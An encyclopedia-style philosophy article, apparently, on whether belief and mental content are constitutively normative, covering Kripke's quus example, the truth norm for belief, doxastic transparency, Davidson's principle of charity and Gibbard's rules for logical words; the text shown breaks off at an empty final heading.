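# Whether mental content is constitutively normative

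## What it means to say that a thought is governed by norms

The normativity of mental content concerns the standards that apply to states such as believing, intending and wanting. Few people would dispute that someone who believes, on no evidence, that her neighbour is a thief believes something she ought not to believe. Philosophers disagree about where the "ought" comes from. Some hold that a state cannot be a belief, or be about anything in particular, unless some "ought" of this kind applies to it. Others hold that a belief is a psychological fact like any other, and that the standards come from morality or from what people happen to want. The modern debate began with Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), there is still little consensus.

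### Attitudes and contents

Suppose Maria believes that the shop is open, her brother wants it to be open, and the shopkeeper intends it to be. An attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or intending, and its content is what someone believes, wants or intends. Here the three attitudes differ but share the content that the shop is open. Philosophers often call a content a proposition, and using the word need not commit them to a substantial theory. In the encyclopedia's usage, a proposition is anything that essentially has truth conditions, and it is what attitudes are directed towards. A truth condition is the way things have to be for the content to be true. For Maria's belief to be true, the shop has to be open.

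Wants and intentions are not true or false as beliefs are, but events can still match them or fail to match them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives these examples. If I believe that the cat is on the mat, the cat's being on the mat makes my belief true. If I intend to see Sartre's *No Exit* on Wednesday, going to the play fulfils the intention and staying at home to grade exams does not. If I want to smoke a particular cigar, smoking a different one does not satisfy the desire. These are satisfaction conditions, and so far they involve no "ought". A man who wants his rival dead has a desire with a definite satisfaction condition, but it does not follow that the desire ought to be satisfied.

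Belief and desire differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is to fit the world, whereas the world is to fit a desire. When Maria arrives and finds the shutters down, she gives up her belief that the shop is open. Her brother, who wants it to be open, goes on wanting this and perhaps knocks. Intention has the same direction of fit as desire. But the phrase "is to" is ambiguous. It may mean only that people generally revise beliefs that don't fit the world and act on their desires, or it may mean that they ought to. On the second reading, the difference between believing and wanting already involves a norm.

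### Kripke's sum

Kripke's example concerns the meaning of a sign, but it carries over to thoughts. Imagine a woman who has done many additions, though never with numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since the numbers go on for ever and people do not.) Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. Perhaps, he suggests, she has never used "+" for addition at all. Perhaps she has always used it for another function, "quus", which works like this:

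x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer she has ever given fits quus exactly as well as it fits plus. So what makes it true that she meant plus?

The sceptic is questioning what her sign means, not her arithmetic or memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that "125" can be correct in two senses. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which nobody questions. It is also the right answer for her to give, but only if her sign stands for addition. She cannot settle whether it does by pointing to an instruction she once gave herself about this sum, because she never gave one. A general instruction would not help either, since the sceptic can give its words a deviant reading as well.

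A natural reply is that she means addition because she is disposed to give the sum when asked to add two numbers. Kripke objects that her dispositions don't cover every case, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who habitually forgets to carry a digit is adding incorrectly, not correctly computing some other function. His last objection is meant to hold even if the others can be answered. A theory of dispositions describes what she *will* answer, but if she means addition, there is an answer she *should* give, whatever she is inclined to say. Kripke writes that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive."

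The objection about mistakes is easily confused with the objection about norms. Philosophers agree that any theory of what people mean must allow for error. But an error may be only a false answer, and it is a further claim that someone who gives a false answer has failed to do something her meaning required. Kripke went on to argue, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about a speaker could meet his sceptic's demands. As Ginsborg recounts in *Going on as one ought*, most philosophers did not accept this conclusion, but many of them kept the premise that meaning is normative and used it to test theories of meaning.

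Boghossian, who had earlier endorsed the premise, argues in *Is Meaning Normative?* that it does not hold up very well for speech. If the woman wants to mislead her questioner, she should not say "125", even though she means addition by "+". At most, she should say it if she wants to tell the truth. He thinks belief is different. If she is thinking in terms of addition, she ought to believe that the answer is 125, whatever she wants and even if a habit of miscalculating inclines her to believe something else. This rests on the truth norm, the claim that one ought to believe something, or may believe it, only if it is true.

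Much of the argument about that norm is about what "correct" means. Everyone agrees that beliefs have correctness conditions. It is correct to believe that the shop is open if and only if the shop is open. But "correct" may just mean "true" here, and Boghossian admits that he once underestimated this point. Wikforss (2001), in *Semantic Normativity*, raises the same doubt about words. If "horse" means horse, then it is true only of horses, but it does not follow that I should apply it only to horses. Dictionaries don't settle this, since they list both "accurate" and "proper" as meanings of "correct".

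### Why "constitutive" matters

If it is raining and you don't want to get wet, you should take your umbrella. In this example from Boghossian, the "should" is genuine, but rain is not thereby a normative phenomenon, because the "should" comes from your wish to stay dry. Facts of any kind can play the role that rain plays here. Even sorting objects into chairs and non-chairs yields an "ought" once somebody adds a suitable rule about chairs.

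Showing that people ought to have true beliefs therefore does little to show that belief is constitutively normative. People might want the truth, need it to get what they want, or have a moral duty not to be careless. Belief would then be normative only in the way rain is. Rain matters to people who mind getting wet, but it would still be rain if nobody did. A normativist about belief makes the stronger claim that a state not governed by the norm would not be a belief.

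"Would not be" can mean that there could not be such a state unless the norm were in force, or that nobody could understand what such a state is without understanding the norm. In *The Normativity of Content*, Boghossian (2003) adopts the second reading in reply to Allan Gibbard. Gibbard had taken a norm to be constitutive of a belief if it follows, by logic and the meanings of the words, from the statement that someone has the belief.

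Boghossian objects that implication is too weak a standard. "Snow is white" implies "snow is white or grass is green", but a child can understand the first without having the concept of grass. And any truth seems to imply that one may believe it, so by Gibbard's standard every fact would be normative. On Boghossian's stricter standard this doesn't follow, because someone can understand what it is for a climber to have reached the summit of Everest without having any idea of what people ought to do or think. The open question is whether someone could also understand what it is to *believe* that the climber reached it without having any such idea.

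### Kinds of norm

Norms come in several kinds, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

Prescriptive norms require people to do or believe certain things, such as to give back a book they borrowed. Evaluative norms specify which states of affairs are good or fitting, and they need not be addressed to anybody, as with the claim that there ought to be more trees in the street. Prescriptions are widely held to bind people only if they are able to comply ("ought implies can") and able to do otherwise, since there is little point in prescribing the inevitable. Both principles have critics. Neither applies to evaluations. It would be good if nobody ever fell ill, for example, although no one can bring that about. A prescriptive norm would determine what Maria ought to believe about the shop, while an evaluative norm would imply only that a true belief about it is good to have.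 Most of the literature is about prescriptions.

Instrumental norms specify how to reach a goal that someone happens to have. In the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's stock example, if you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it. Anyone who doesn't want that can ignore the norm. The link between heating and habitability is also contingent, because in a warmer climate the hut would be habitable without heating.

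A chess player who wants to castle, by contrast, has to move her king and one of her rooks in a certain way. Her "has to" also depends on a wish, but the moves are not a means to castling, because under the rules of chess, making them is what castling is. Rules like these, which create the activity they regulate, are constitutive rules. The American philosopher John Searle proposed a standard form for them, "doing X counts as doing Y in context C", and it suits many cases. In soccer, for example, kicking the ball into the netted box counts as scoring a goal. The form does not suit every case, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meaning and content gives the example of ice hockey, where the ban on spearing is part of what makes the game the game it is, but is a plain prescription. The entry therefore defines constitutive rules more broadly, as rules that must be in force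 for anyone to engage in the activity.

A rule can be constitutive of a practice and still be broken within it. A hockey player who spears an opponent is still playing hockey, which is why the referee sends him off. It is harder to say whether a thinker could break a norm that makes a thought the thought it is and still have that thought, and whether thinkers could follow such a norm without needing a further thought, and a further rule, each time.

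"Oughts" also differ in scope, meaning how much of a sentence they cover. "If your daughter has a fever, you ought to keep her at home" has narrow scope. Once she has the fever, the only way to comply is to keep her at home, so one can detach the second half as an unconditional obligation. "You ought not to both drink and drive" has wide scope, and is usually written "you ought to (if you drink, not drive)". It only requires avoiding the combination, so a person can comply by not drinking or by not driving.

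The difference between narrow and wide readings matters for thought. Suppose I accept that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet. Boghossian writes that I then ought to accept that the streets are wet. On the narrow reading, I must believe this even if I look out of the window and see that the streets are dry. On the wide reading, I am free to drop one of the first two beliefs instead, which seems sensible. One of Gibbard's examples has the wide form from the start: nobody should accept both that snow was falling at a given place and moment and that none was. This norm leaves open which of the two beliefs to give up.

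### Where the norms are supposed to attach

A constitutive norm could attach to an attitude or to content as such. On the first view, belief has a norm of its own, intention perhaps has another, and merely entertaining an idea may have none. On the second, the norm should apply wherever there is content, in wishes and idle suppositions as much as in beliefs. Boghossian is confident that belief has a constitutive norm, but he regards the claim about content as unresolved.

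Content normativism comes in two versions, which differ over whether the norm or the content comes first. Glüer and Wikforss (2009) distinguished them in *Against Content Normativity* before arguing against both. Content-engendered norms follow from a state's having its content, however it came to have it, just as my obligation to pay you ten pounds follows from my owing you the money. Content-determining norms help to settle which content the state has, in the way that the rules of chess make a piece a bishop by allowing it to move in a certain way. On a determining view, some element of my thinking counts as "not" partly because I am bound not to accept a sentence together with its negation. Glüer and Wikforss treated the two versions as rivals, but later usage allows a philosopher to hold both, with rules fixing the content and the content then creating further obligations.

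According to attitude normativism, some attitudes, above all belief, are constitutively subject to norms. According to content normativism, a state can have content only if norms are in force, whatever the attitude. According to anti-normativism, neither attitudes nor contents are constitutively normative, so any norms that apply to them play no part in making them what they are. The first two views are compatible, and some philosophers argue from the first to the second. An anti-normativist can agree that people ought to believe what is true and carry out what they intend, but denies that they must be subject to such norms in order to believe or intend anything.

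## The case that belief is governed by a norm of truth

A farmer who believes that it is raining when the sky is clear has made a mistake, but one who only hopes for rain or pictures it has not. Attitude normativists take this difference to be part of what believing is. Boghossian bases his argument for the view on what people need to grasp to understand that somebody believes something. Nishi Shah and David Velleman base theirs on what happens when people ask themselves whether to believe something.

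### Marco, Ebenezer and the summit

Suppose Marco says that Ebenezer believes George Mallory reached the summit of Everest. According to Boghossian, Marco doesn't understand his own remark unless he understands that Ebenezer's belief is correct only if Mallory did reach the summit. Boghossian takes this to include an "ought", namely that Ebenezer ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit only if Mallory did.

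The "ought" that governs belief, unlike the one that applies to speakers, does not depend on what anybody wants. Ebenezer may enjoy the heroic version of the story and have no interest in mountaineering history, but he still ought to believe it only if it is true. For Boghossian, this independence from desire is a defining feature of belief.

The "ought" is also objective, in that it applies whether or not anyone can tell what it requires. Ebenezer's evidence might support the belief even though Mallory died lower down. Boghossian doesn't think this makes the norm useless, and he compares it with the advice to buy low and sell high, which investors also can't be sure they are following. He also thinks the more familiar norms of evidence depend on it. In his view, people ought to believe what the evidence supports, and not to believe something when an incompatible alternative has more support,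 because they ought to believe what is true. He admits that philosophers have found it very hard to explain exactly how the norms of evidence follow from the norm of truth.

Gibbard objects that an objective "ought" would turn up everywhere. Take the number of people who were inside the city limits of Parma at six this morning. One thought about that number is correct, so in the objective sense there is a thought I ought to have, though I have no way of knowing which it is. Now apply this to Mallory:

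One ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit if and only if Mallory reached the summit.

Suppose a belief that a man got to the top of a mountain is correct if and only if he did, and that this is true just by the meanings of the words. The two halves of the claim are then equivalent, so if the first is normative, the second must be too. But whether a man got to the top of a mountain is a clear example of a non-normative fact. The same reasoning works for any fact, so every fact would be normative, and belief would not be special.

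Boghossian first replies that only one direction of the equivalence holds. He accepts that one ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit only if he did. He rejects the converse, that if Mallory reached the summit one ought to believe it, because in its general form this would oblige people to believe every truth there is. Nobody can do that, and "ought" implies "can". It would still be correct to believe any truth, however many there are. Boghossian recognizes that this does not fully answer the objection, because it still seems that if Mallory reached the summit, one *may* believe that he did, and a permission is as normative as an obligation.

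He therefore adopts the stricter sense of "constitutive" described in the previous section, which depends on what a person has to understand. By that standard, the fact about Ebenezer is normative and the fact about the mountain is not.

This answers Gibbard, but the case now depends entirely on the claim about what Marco has to understand. An opponent can grant that Marco must know the condition under which Ebenezer's belief would be true, but deny that he needs any view about what Ebenezer *ought* to believe. Boghossian says little to persuade such an opponent beyond remarking that correctness seems to be normative. The normativist would have a stronger case if the norm explained some feature of belief that truth conditions alone did not.

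### How "should I believe it?" becomes "is it true?"

Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, proposes that belief has a feature philosophers call transparency. When you ask whether to believe something, you turn to asking whether it is true, and the answer to the second question settles the first. Suppose a colleague tells you that your office will close in the spring, and you wonder whether to believe her. You will probably think about where she heard it and when the lease runs out. You may also notice that believing it would ruin your weekend, but this does nothing to settle whether to believe it.

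Shah thinks that people who ask themselves what to believe don't just happen to want true beliefs. If they did, then after finding out that the office was closing, they would have to recall that it is good to believe truths before deciding to believe it. They take no such step, and Shah concludes that truth is "not an optional end" for them. Pascal Engel, another normativist, also says that the question whether to believe something leads immediately to the question whether it is true. Imagining and assuming don't work this way. You can decide to imagine winning an award because it is pleasant to imagine, and in an argument you can assume something you know to be false.

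In *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), Shah and Velleman turn this observation into an argument ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). Someone who believes, assumes or imagines something treats it as true, whereas someone who wants something treats it as still to be made true. Shah and Velleman call treating something as true acceptance. They don't think behaviour separates belief from other kinds of acceptance, because people who assume something, and perhaps even people who imagine it, are also disposed to act as if it were true.

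Beliefs and assumptions differ in how people form them and give them up. People keep an assumption for as long as it is useful to the inquiry or argument, but they tend to give up a belief when the evidence turns against it. In this sense, beliefs are "regulated for truth". Shah and Velleman add a second difference, which is that someone who classifies an attitude as a belief also applies a standard to it, that it is correct if and only if its content is true.

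They illustrate this with a person who adds up a long column of figures and gets 1,234. She may say that she thinks the total is 1,234 but won't believe it until she has checked, so for now she is treating it as a hypothesis. If the total is wrong, she has not done anything incorrect, since testing hypotheses would be impossible if people could only hold true ones. Once she stops checking and counts it as a belief, she has made a mistake if the total is wrong.

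The second difference is needed because the tendency of beliefs, by nature, to respond to evidence doesn't explain why evidence is all that matters when people deliberate about what to believe. People also believe things because they would like them to be true. A mother may be convinced, against strong evidence, that her son didn't steal the money. If an attitude were a belief only when nothing but evidence had shaped it, her conviction wouldn't be a belief, although it plainly is one. If an attitude were a belief as long as evidence had *some* influence on it, her conviction would count, but there would no longer be any reason why people who ask themselves what to believe should set their wishes aside completely. They could weigh truth against comfort. Shah called this the teleologist's dilemma. "Teleologists" explain belief by an aim or function of getting at the truth, as Velleman did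 before Shah persuaded him to give up the claim that belief's standard of correctness follows from its aim.

Shah and Velleman escape the dilemma by putting the strict requirement in the concept of belief, while allowing beliefs themselves to respond only loosely to evidence. They define deliberation as reasoning aimed at a result that meets the norms for results of that kind. When you ask whether to believe that the office is closing, you think of the possible result as a belief, and therefore as correct if and only if the office is closing. So you have to aim at believing it only if it is true, and the only way to do that by reasoning is to consider whether it is true. The concept of imagining includes no such standard, so when you ask whether to imagine the office closing, you may imagine whatever you like.

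Wishful beliefs are still possible, because people form many beliefs without asking what to believe, and so without using the concept of belief. On this view, toddlers and animals have beliefs without having the concept. Wishes can also influence someone who does deliberate, as long as she does not treat them as relevant to what to believe. Some psychological evidence supports this. Wald (2015), in *Transparency and Reasons for Belief*, cites studies in which people who had an incentive to reach a certain conclusion spent longer looking at the evidence for it and searching their memories for instances that supported it. The incentive affected how they handled the evidence, but they did not use it in their reasoning as a ground for the conclusion.

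Practical reasons sometimes seem to settle what to believe. Pascal argued that belief in God is a good bet, but as Shah and Velleman point out, accepting his argument won't make anyone believe in God. Pascal knew this, and advised people who accepted the wager to go to church and take part in its rites in the hope that belief would follow. In other cases the stakes legitimately affect how long to go on checking. It can be wise to believe that there is a predator in the shadows rather than merely suspect it, and a mathematician who seems to have proved Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above two is the sum of two primes) should go on merely suspecting that it is true for a good while. Shah and Velleman reply that these people already accept the proposition, and are deciding only whether to class it as a belief or as a hypothesis.

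Shah and Velleman argue against the suggestion that the standard for belief is good evidence rather than truth, because there would then be no single standard. Mathematicians rely on proof, doctors on tests, and someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow relies on past experience. These methods have little in common except that they are all ways of finding out what is true.

Normativists disagree on some details. Ralph Wedgwood treats the saying that belief aims at truth as a metaphor, since beliefs are "not little archers armed with little bows and arrows". He thinks it can only mean that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and he takes this to be a fact about the essence of belief. Shah and Velleman hold that the concept of belief also includes responsiveness to evidence, and in their joint paper they understand calling a belief correct as applying a norm to it rather than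 describing it. Engel agrees that a norm governs belief but takes it to be a norm of knowledge, so a lucky guess that turned out to be true would still fall short.

### Whether the norm is strong enough

Since nobody can be obliged to believe every truth, most normativists state the norm as a permission: one may believe something if and only if it is true. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms to keep up standards of belief*, argue that a permission cannot explain transparency. Sullivan-Bissett's *Explaining doxastic transparency* (2017) gives an example in which she has plenty of evidence that her partner is unfaithful, but badly needs to stay calm until she has finished her paper. She weighs the evidence and concludes that he is unfaithful. The norm now permits her to believe it but doesn't require her to, and she has an excellent reason not to. Yet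 having concluded that he is unfaithful, she can't avoid believing it. If she had accepted only a permission, the question of what to believe should still have been open.

Shah and Velleman saw that their standard permits belief without requiring it. They answer that someone who deliberates about whether to believe something is committed to believing it if that would be correct, and that this commitment supplies the missing requirement. A course handout on their argument, *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), raises the same difficulty with an example from chess. Knowing that it would be correct to move my bishop to a certain square doesn't settle whether to move it there, because other moves may be correct too. The handout suggests supposing that at any time exactly one of believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement is correct, and that a person who considers the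 matter can't avoid all three. Only one option is then permitted, so the permission amounts to a requirement.

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reject both kinds of answer. They argue that if the deliberator's commitment has to be added, the norm alone doesn't explain transparency. And a commitment to reaching a belief need not exclude other grounds for rejecting one, such as that it would be too painful. The normativist could add that deliberation by its nature allows no ground for rejecting a belief except its falsity, but then the nature of deliberation explains transparency and the norm isn't needed. On the three options, Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof draw on Jane Friedman's work on suspended judgement. Friedman describes someone who suspends judgement because she thinks it morally corrupt to have any beliefs about Middle East politics. If people can suspend judgement for such reasons, a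 permission to believe still leaves suspending judgement as an option.

Friedman's example seems the weaker of these objections. It is easy to understand someone who refuses to look into who broke a ceasefire, but much harder to understand someone who has concluded that one side broke it and, on moral grounds, suspends judgement about whether that side did. The objection to the added commitment is also less damaging than it looks, because Shah and Velleman never offered the norm as a complete explanation. They always combined the concept of belief with an account of deliberation.

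The combination does expose the normativist to a different challenge, though. A deliberator who is committed to believing what is correct must be committed to some standard, but it isn't obvious that the standard has to involve an "ought". Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof compare it with the specification for a well-made spanner. We can judge that a spanner doesn't meet the specification without thinking that anybody ought to do anything about it. Similarly, "a belief is correct if and only if it is true" may only specify what meets the standard for beliefs. If people in fact endorse that standard when they deliberate, this would explain why they look only to truth. A normativist has to show that endorsing the standard involves recognising that one *ought* to meet it.

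Wald doubts that recognising an "ought" could explain transparency, because people can break norms they accept. Suppose a friend asks what you think of his bad haircut, and you accept a norm against lying. You may still lie to spare his feelings. Even if you agree with Kant that nothing ever outweighs that norm, you may lie out of weakness of will. But nobody can knowingly conclude that something is true and then believe the opposite because it is more pleasant. In *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief* (2013), Steglich-Petersen similarly thinks that a pattern without exceptions is unlikely to come from people following a norm.

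The normativist's best reply, according to Wald, is that the norm on belief silences other considerations rather than merely outweighing them, so that they do not count as reasons for believing at all. He borrows an example from Joseph Raz, who remarks that nobody can choose to have a coffee because he loves Sophocles, since a love of Sophocles is no reason to drink coffee. Similarly, perhaps people can't believe something for the sake of comfort because, in thinking of it as a belief, they already regard comfort as no reason for it. Shah's text supports this reading, since he writes that using the concept of belief sets off a strong disposition to block influences unrelated to evidence.

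To test this reply, Wald imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless you believe that the earth is flat. You would have good reason to read flat-earth pamphlets or visit a hypnotist. He thinks it would be strange if this roundabout method were reasonable but adopting the belief directly, supposing you could, were irrational. So the threat would be a perfectly good reason to believe if people could believe for reasons of that kind. If so, the threat is not a reason because people are unable to believe on the basis of it, and Shah and Velleman have the explanation backwards.

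One could object that it is pointless to ask what would be reasonable in an impossible situation. Wald therefore adds a man who isn't sure whether he can believe at will, and who tries to when the demon threatens him. He doesn't seem irrational, whereas someone who tried to believe that the earth is flat to annoy his philosophy teacher would. This contrast counts against the claim that all considerations other than evidence are equally irrelevant. It counts less against the more modest claim that a false belief is incorrect, because a normativist can say that the false belief the man tried to acquire to save the world would be incorrect but well worth having.

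### Aims and functions

Steglich-Petersen thinks that the deliberator's aim alone can explain transparency. He first corrects the description of transparency. People can ask themselves whether belief in an afterlife would be comforting, and can think that this is relevant to whether to believe in one, but these thoughts won't by themselves make them believe in it. So he restates transparency as the claim that, when someone consciously decides whether to believe something, her decision can lead directly to a belief only if she bases it solely on considerations that she takes to bear on whether it is true.

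The limit is just as strict, he observes, for someone who simply asks whether there is an afterlife, without thinking about belief. She can't knowingly settle that question by considering what would be comforting either. The two facts are so similar that they probably have the same explanation, and since her question doesn't involve the concept of belief, that concept shouldn't be needed to explain the first fact.

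His explanation relies on the general principle that nobody can do something with a certain aim while aware that doing it will not further that aim. If a man said that he rolled over in bed twice every morning to improve his health, and that he knew it did nothing for his health, we would doubt one of the two statements. Similarly, somebody who is trying to decide whether there is an afterlife is trying to get the answer right. If she knowingly decided on the basis of comfort, she would not be trying to get it right, and so would not be trying to decide whether there is one. Wishful thinking is still possible, because the principle applies only to what people are aware of.

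Steglich-Petersen suggests that "should I believe it?" turns into "is it true?" because in typical cases the two questions are the same. For example, Bob wants to know whether it is sunny on the Costa Brava, and two weather services disagree. "Now I wonder what to believe!" he says, and checks which service is more reliable. He is wondering about the weather, not about which belief he should have. On another occasion Bob, troubled by the thought of death, wonders whether it would be a good idea to believe in an afterlife despite the lack of evidence. This time he is asking about belief, and his question does not immediately turn into one about truth.

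Sullivan-Bissett objects to explanations that appeal to aims because aims compete with one another. If she is behind with her writing, for example, she may run three kilometres instead of five. If truth were an aim of belief, she should be able to trade it off in the same way, declining to believe that her partner is unfaithful so that she can remain calm. This is a good objection to the view that every belief has its own aim, but it is less effective against Steglich-Petersen's later proposal. On that proposal, if she let her need for calm decide the matter, she would have stopped trying to find out whether her partner was unfaithful.

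The proposal leaves it unclear why she can't refuse to believe what she has found out. A natural answer is that finding something out already means believing it, but that makes transparency look rather trivial. Steglich-Petersen doesn't think it is trivial, but he points out that if it were, there would be nothing for the concept of belief to explain. In that case, transparency wouldn't help the normativist either.

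Sullivan-Bissett thinks that teleologists and normativists both wrongly explain transparency by something the thinker does, such as pursuing an aim or honouring a commitment. She objects that people find themselves believing what they take to be true whether they like it or not. She proposes that a state is a belief because of its role in action. Given a person's desires, the state by itself disposes her to behave in ways that would satisfy those desires if its content were true. Transparency is a further fact about beliefs like ours, which she explains by a biological function of the mechanisms that produce them. Her paper with Noordhof develops this into the view that beliefs get their standard of correctness from a biological function, and that people endorse this standard when they deliberate. On this view, explaining the standard requires no "ought", just as explaining why a heart that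 doesn't pump is defective requires none.

If Sullivan-Bissett is right, transparency depends on our biological history, and creatures with a different history might have beliefs without it. Shah denies that this is possible, because he thinks the nature of deliberating about what to believe requires transparency. Sullivan-Bissett accepts the possibility and does not see it as a problem for her account. Some creatures might have attitudes that guide their actions much as our beliefs guide ours, but openly adopt some of these attitudes for comfort and feel no need to find evidence for them. On her account, these creatures have beliefs and merely deliberate differently from us. Shah and Velleman would have to say that the creatures are not asking themselves what to believe when they decide which of these attitudes to adopt.

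## The case that norms fix what a thought is about

The truth norm applies to every belief in the same way. It counts against the farmer's belief that it is raining if the sky is clear, and against Ebenezer's belief about Mallory if Mallory died lower down. But it can't explain why one belief is about rain and the other about a mountaineer, because nobody can apply it without already knowing what the person believes. Some philosophers think other norms explain this. In their view, a thought is about rain partly because of what the thinker ought to conclude from it, or ought not to accept along with it.

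Kripke's example shows the appeal of the idea. All the woman's past answers fit both plus and quus, and she is disposed to make some mistakes. But the norms for the two functions differ, even for sums she would get wrong and sums too long for her to attempt. So whatever settles which norms bind her also settles what she is thinking. The difficulty is explaining why one set of norms binds her rather than the other.

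*Thoughts and oughts* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of norm that might fix what a thought is about: objective norms of correctness, subjective norms of rationality and the norms of social practices. Donald Davidson, Allan Gibbard and Ralph Wedgwood appeal to rationality in different ways, and Robert Brandom appeals to social practices.

### Davidson and the traveller

Davidson, an American philosopher, asked how an observer could work out what someone thinks and means without knowing any of it in advance. The observer can see what the person does, hear what she says and look at her surroundings. But people act on beliefs and desires together, so any single action fits many combinations of the two.

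Imagine that Nora, in Honolulu, boards a ship that is sailing east. (Tahiti lies east of Honolulu, though also a long way south.) Here are three explanations:

In case A, she wants to go to Tahiti and believes that Tahiti is to the east and that the ship is sailing east. In case B, she has the same desire but believes that Tahiti is to the west and that the ship is sailing west. In case C, she wants to avoid Tahiti and believes that Tahiti is to the west and that the ship is sailing east.

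Each of them makes it sensible for her to board. Suppose she has a guidebook to Tahiti in her bag, and this morning she told a friend that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. On both B and C, she believes that Tahiti is to the west, so an observer could keep either only by adding that she lied to her friend for no reason. To keep C, the observer would also have to add that she likes reading about places she can't stand. Explanation A needs no such additions. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the observer should choose A, because the best interpretation of a person is the one that makes her attitudes most coherent and her beliefs mostly true.

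Davidson meant more by this than ordinary scientific good sense, like preferring a simple hypothesis to a complicated one. Yoo, in *The Normativity of Intentionality*, quotes Davidson's example, from which Nora's is adapted. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are sure that she believes the latter, it is probably a mistake to interpret one of her remarks as showing that she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu. Davidson's reason is that a belief is the belief it is largely because of its logical relations to other attitudes, so changing those relations would make it a different belief. He is not relying on evidence that people rarely contradict themselves. A state of Nora's that didn't conflict at all with her belief that Honolulu is west of Tahiti could hardly be the belief that Tahiti is west of Honolulu.

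Charity has to include truth as well as coherence. Suppose the observer swaps east and west throughout explanation A and everything else Nora believes. In this version she believes that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, that the ship is sailing west and that the sun rises in the west, and by "east" she means west. Her beliefs are as consistent as before, and they lead her to the same ship and the same remarks. The objection to this version is that nearly all her beliefs about direction would be false.

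Davidson held that thoughts are special because an observer can identify them only by finding them reasonable by the observer's own standards. An astronomer, by contrast, can identify a black hole without finding it reasonable. Davidson thought this was why neurophysiology could never replace talk of beliefs and desires, and why there could be no strict laws of thought and behaviour. He did not mean that an observer praises or blames Nora in saying what she believes. As Yoo points out, people mostly report one another's thoughts with complete neutrality. Nor are thoughts special because they can be good or bad of their kind, since clocks and livers can be too.

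Some philosophers who accept charity deny that it is a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that if attitudes must be largely rational to be attitudes at all, then the principle determines what attitudes are and has no bearing on how anyone should think. Birds must mostly keep together to be a flock, for example, but no bird is obliged to keep up. A defender of Davidson can answer that "keeping together" is easy to define without mentioning standards, whereas the pattern an observer looks for in Nora is whatever it would be reasonable for her to think, and nobody has written that down as a list. This is a fair reply about the observer, who has to use norms of reasoning to find out what Nora believes. But it doesn't follow that the norms help make it true that Nora believes it, since people also use standards of good measurement to find out how tall a building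 is, and those standards don't help make it that tall.

### Rules for "not" and "something"

Gibbard suggests that what people are thinking depends on the rules they follow in thinking it. One such rule is that nobody ought to accept both that it was snowing and that it wasn't, for the same place and time. Another is that nobody ought to accept that snow is white, entertain the thought that something is white, and yet not accept that something is white. (Without the condition about entertaining the thought, people would have to draw every consequence of everything they accept.) These "oughts" are subjective, which means they depend on what else the thinker accepts and not on whether it really was snowing.

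An example shows how far such rules can fix what a thought is about. Suppose we know only that a thinker has some thought, X, which she ought not to accept together with the thought that it was snowing. X could be the thought that it was not snowing, but it could also be the thought that the day was hot and cloudless. We need a further rule to identify X as the thought that it was not snowing. Anyone who accepts something that rules out snow, such as that the day was mild and dry, ought to accept X if she considers it. The thought that it was not snowing obeys this rule because it rules out snow and claims nothing more. The thought that the day was hot and cloudless doesn't, since a mild, dry day need not be hot or cloudless.

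"Something" works similarly. Gibbard's rule distinguishes it from "everything", because a person who accepts that snow is white can rightly decline to accept that everything is white. But the rule also fits a trivially true thought, such as that whatever is white is white. A further rule is therefore needed. From the thought that something is white, one may conclude only what would follow whichever thing was white, such as that something is coloured. That conclusion does not follow from the trivial thought. Together, the two rules leave very little room for the thought to be about anything else.

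One of Boghossian's three objections to this way of arguing that content is normative is that a thought's role in reasoning need not be described by rules about what people ought to infer. Most philosophers who think that this role fixes a thought's content describe it only in terms of what people are disposed to infer. Another objection is that Kripke presented the normativity of meaning as something obvious that any theory of meaning had to respect, so it is odd to defend it by relying on one disputed theory.

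A normativist might answer the objection about dispositions with "tonk", a word the logician Arthur Prior invented. Its two rules allow one to infer "A tonk B" from any claim A, and B from "A tonk B". Someone trained to follow both could infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white". Her dispositions with the word would be definite, but there is nothing she could be thinking when she used it. The normativist can explain this by saying that nobody ought to reason that way, so the rules aren't in force and the word has no content. An opponent of normativism can instead say that no possible state of the world would make "A tonk B" true exactly when the rules require. Tonk therefore shows that not every set of dispositions yields a content, but it doesn't show that the restriction has to be a norm.

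Boghossian's third objection concerns words like "water", "gold" and "tiger", which stand for natural kinds. A person has to accept hardly any truths about water to think about it. She may doubt that it is always liquid, or that it is good to drink, and still think about water. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear, drinkable stuff in its rivers is a different chemical compound. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on the other planet make exactly the same inferences, but only the woman on Earth is thinking about water.

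The obvious reply is to add rules that connect thoughts to a person's surroundings, such as a rule that she ought to apply "water" only to the stuff in these rivers. That would separate the two women. But the woman on Earth seems to be bound by a rule about our stuff, and her double by a rule about the other, because each has been in contact with the stuff on her own planet. The contact then makes the difference, and the rule adds little. Gibbard's approach is therefore strongest for logical words. A content normativist can accept this, because the view as usually stated requires only that norms help to determine content, but she then needs some other explanation of why norms are needed for "water" at all.

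### Jerry, Tyler and the word "means"

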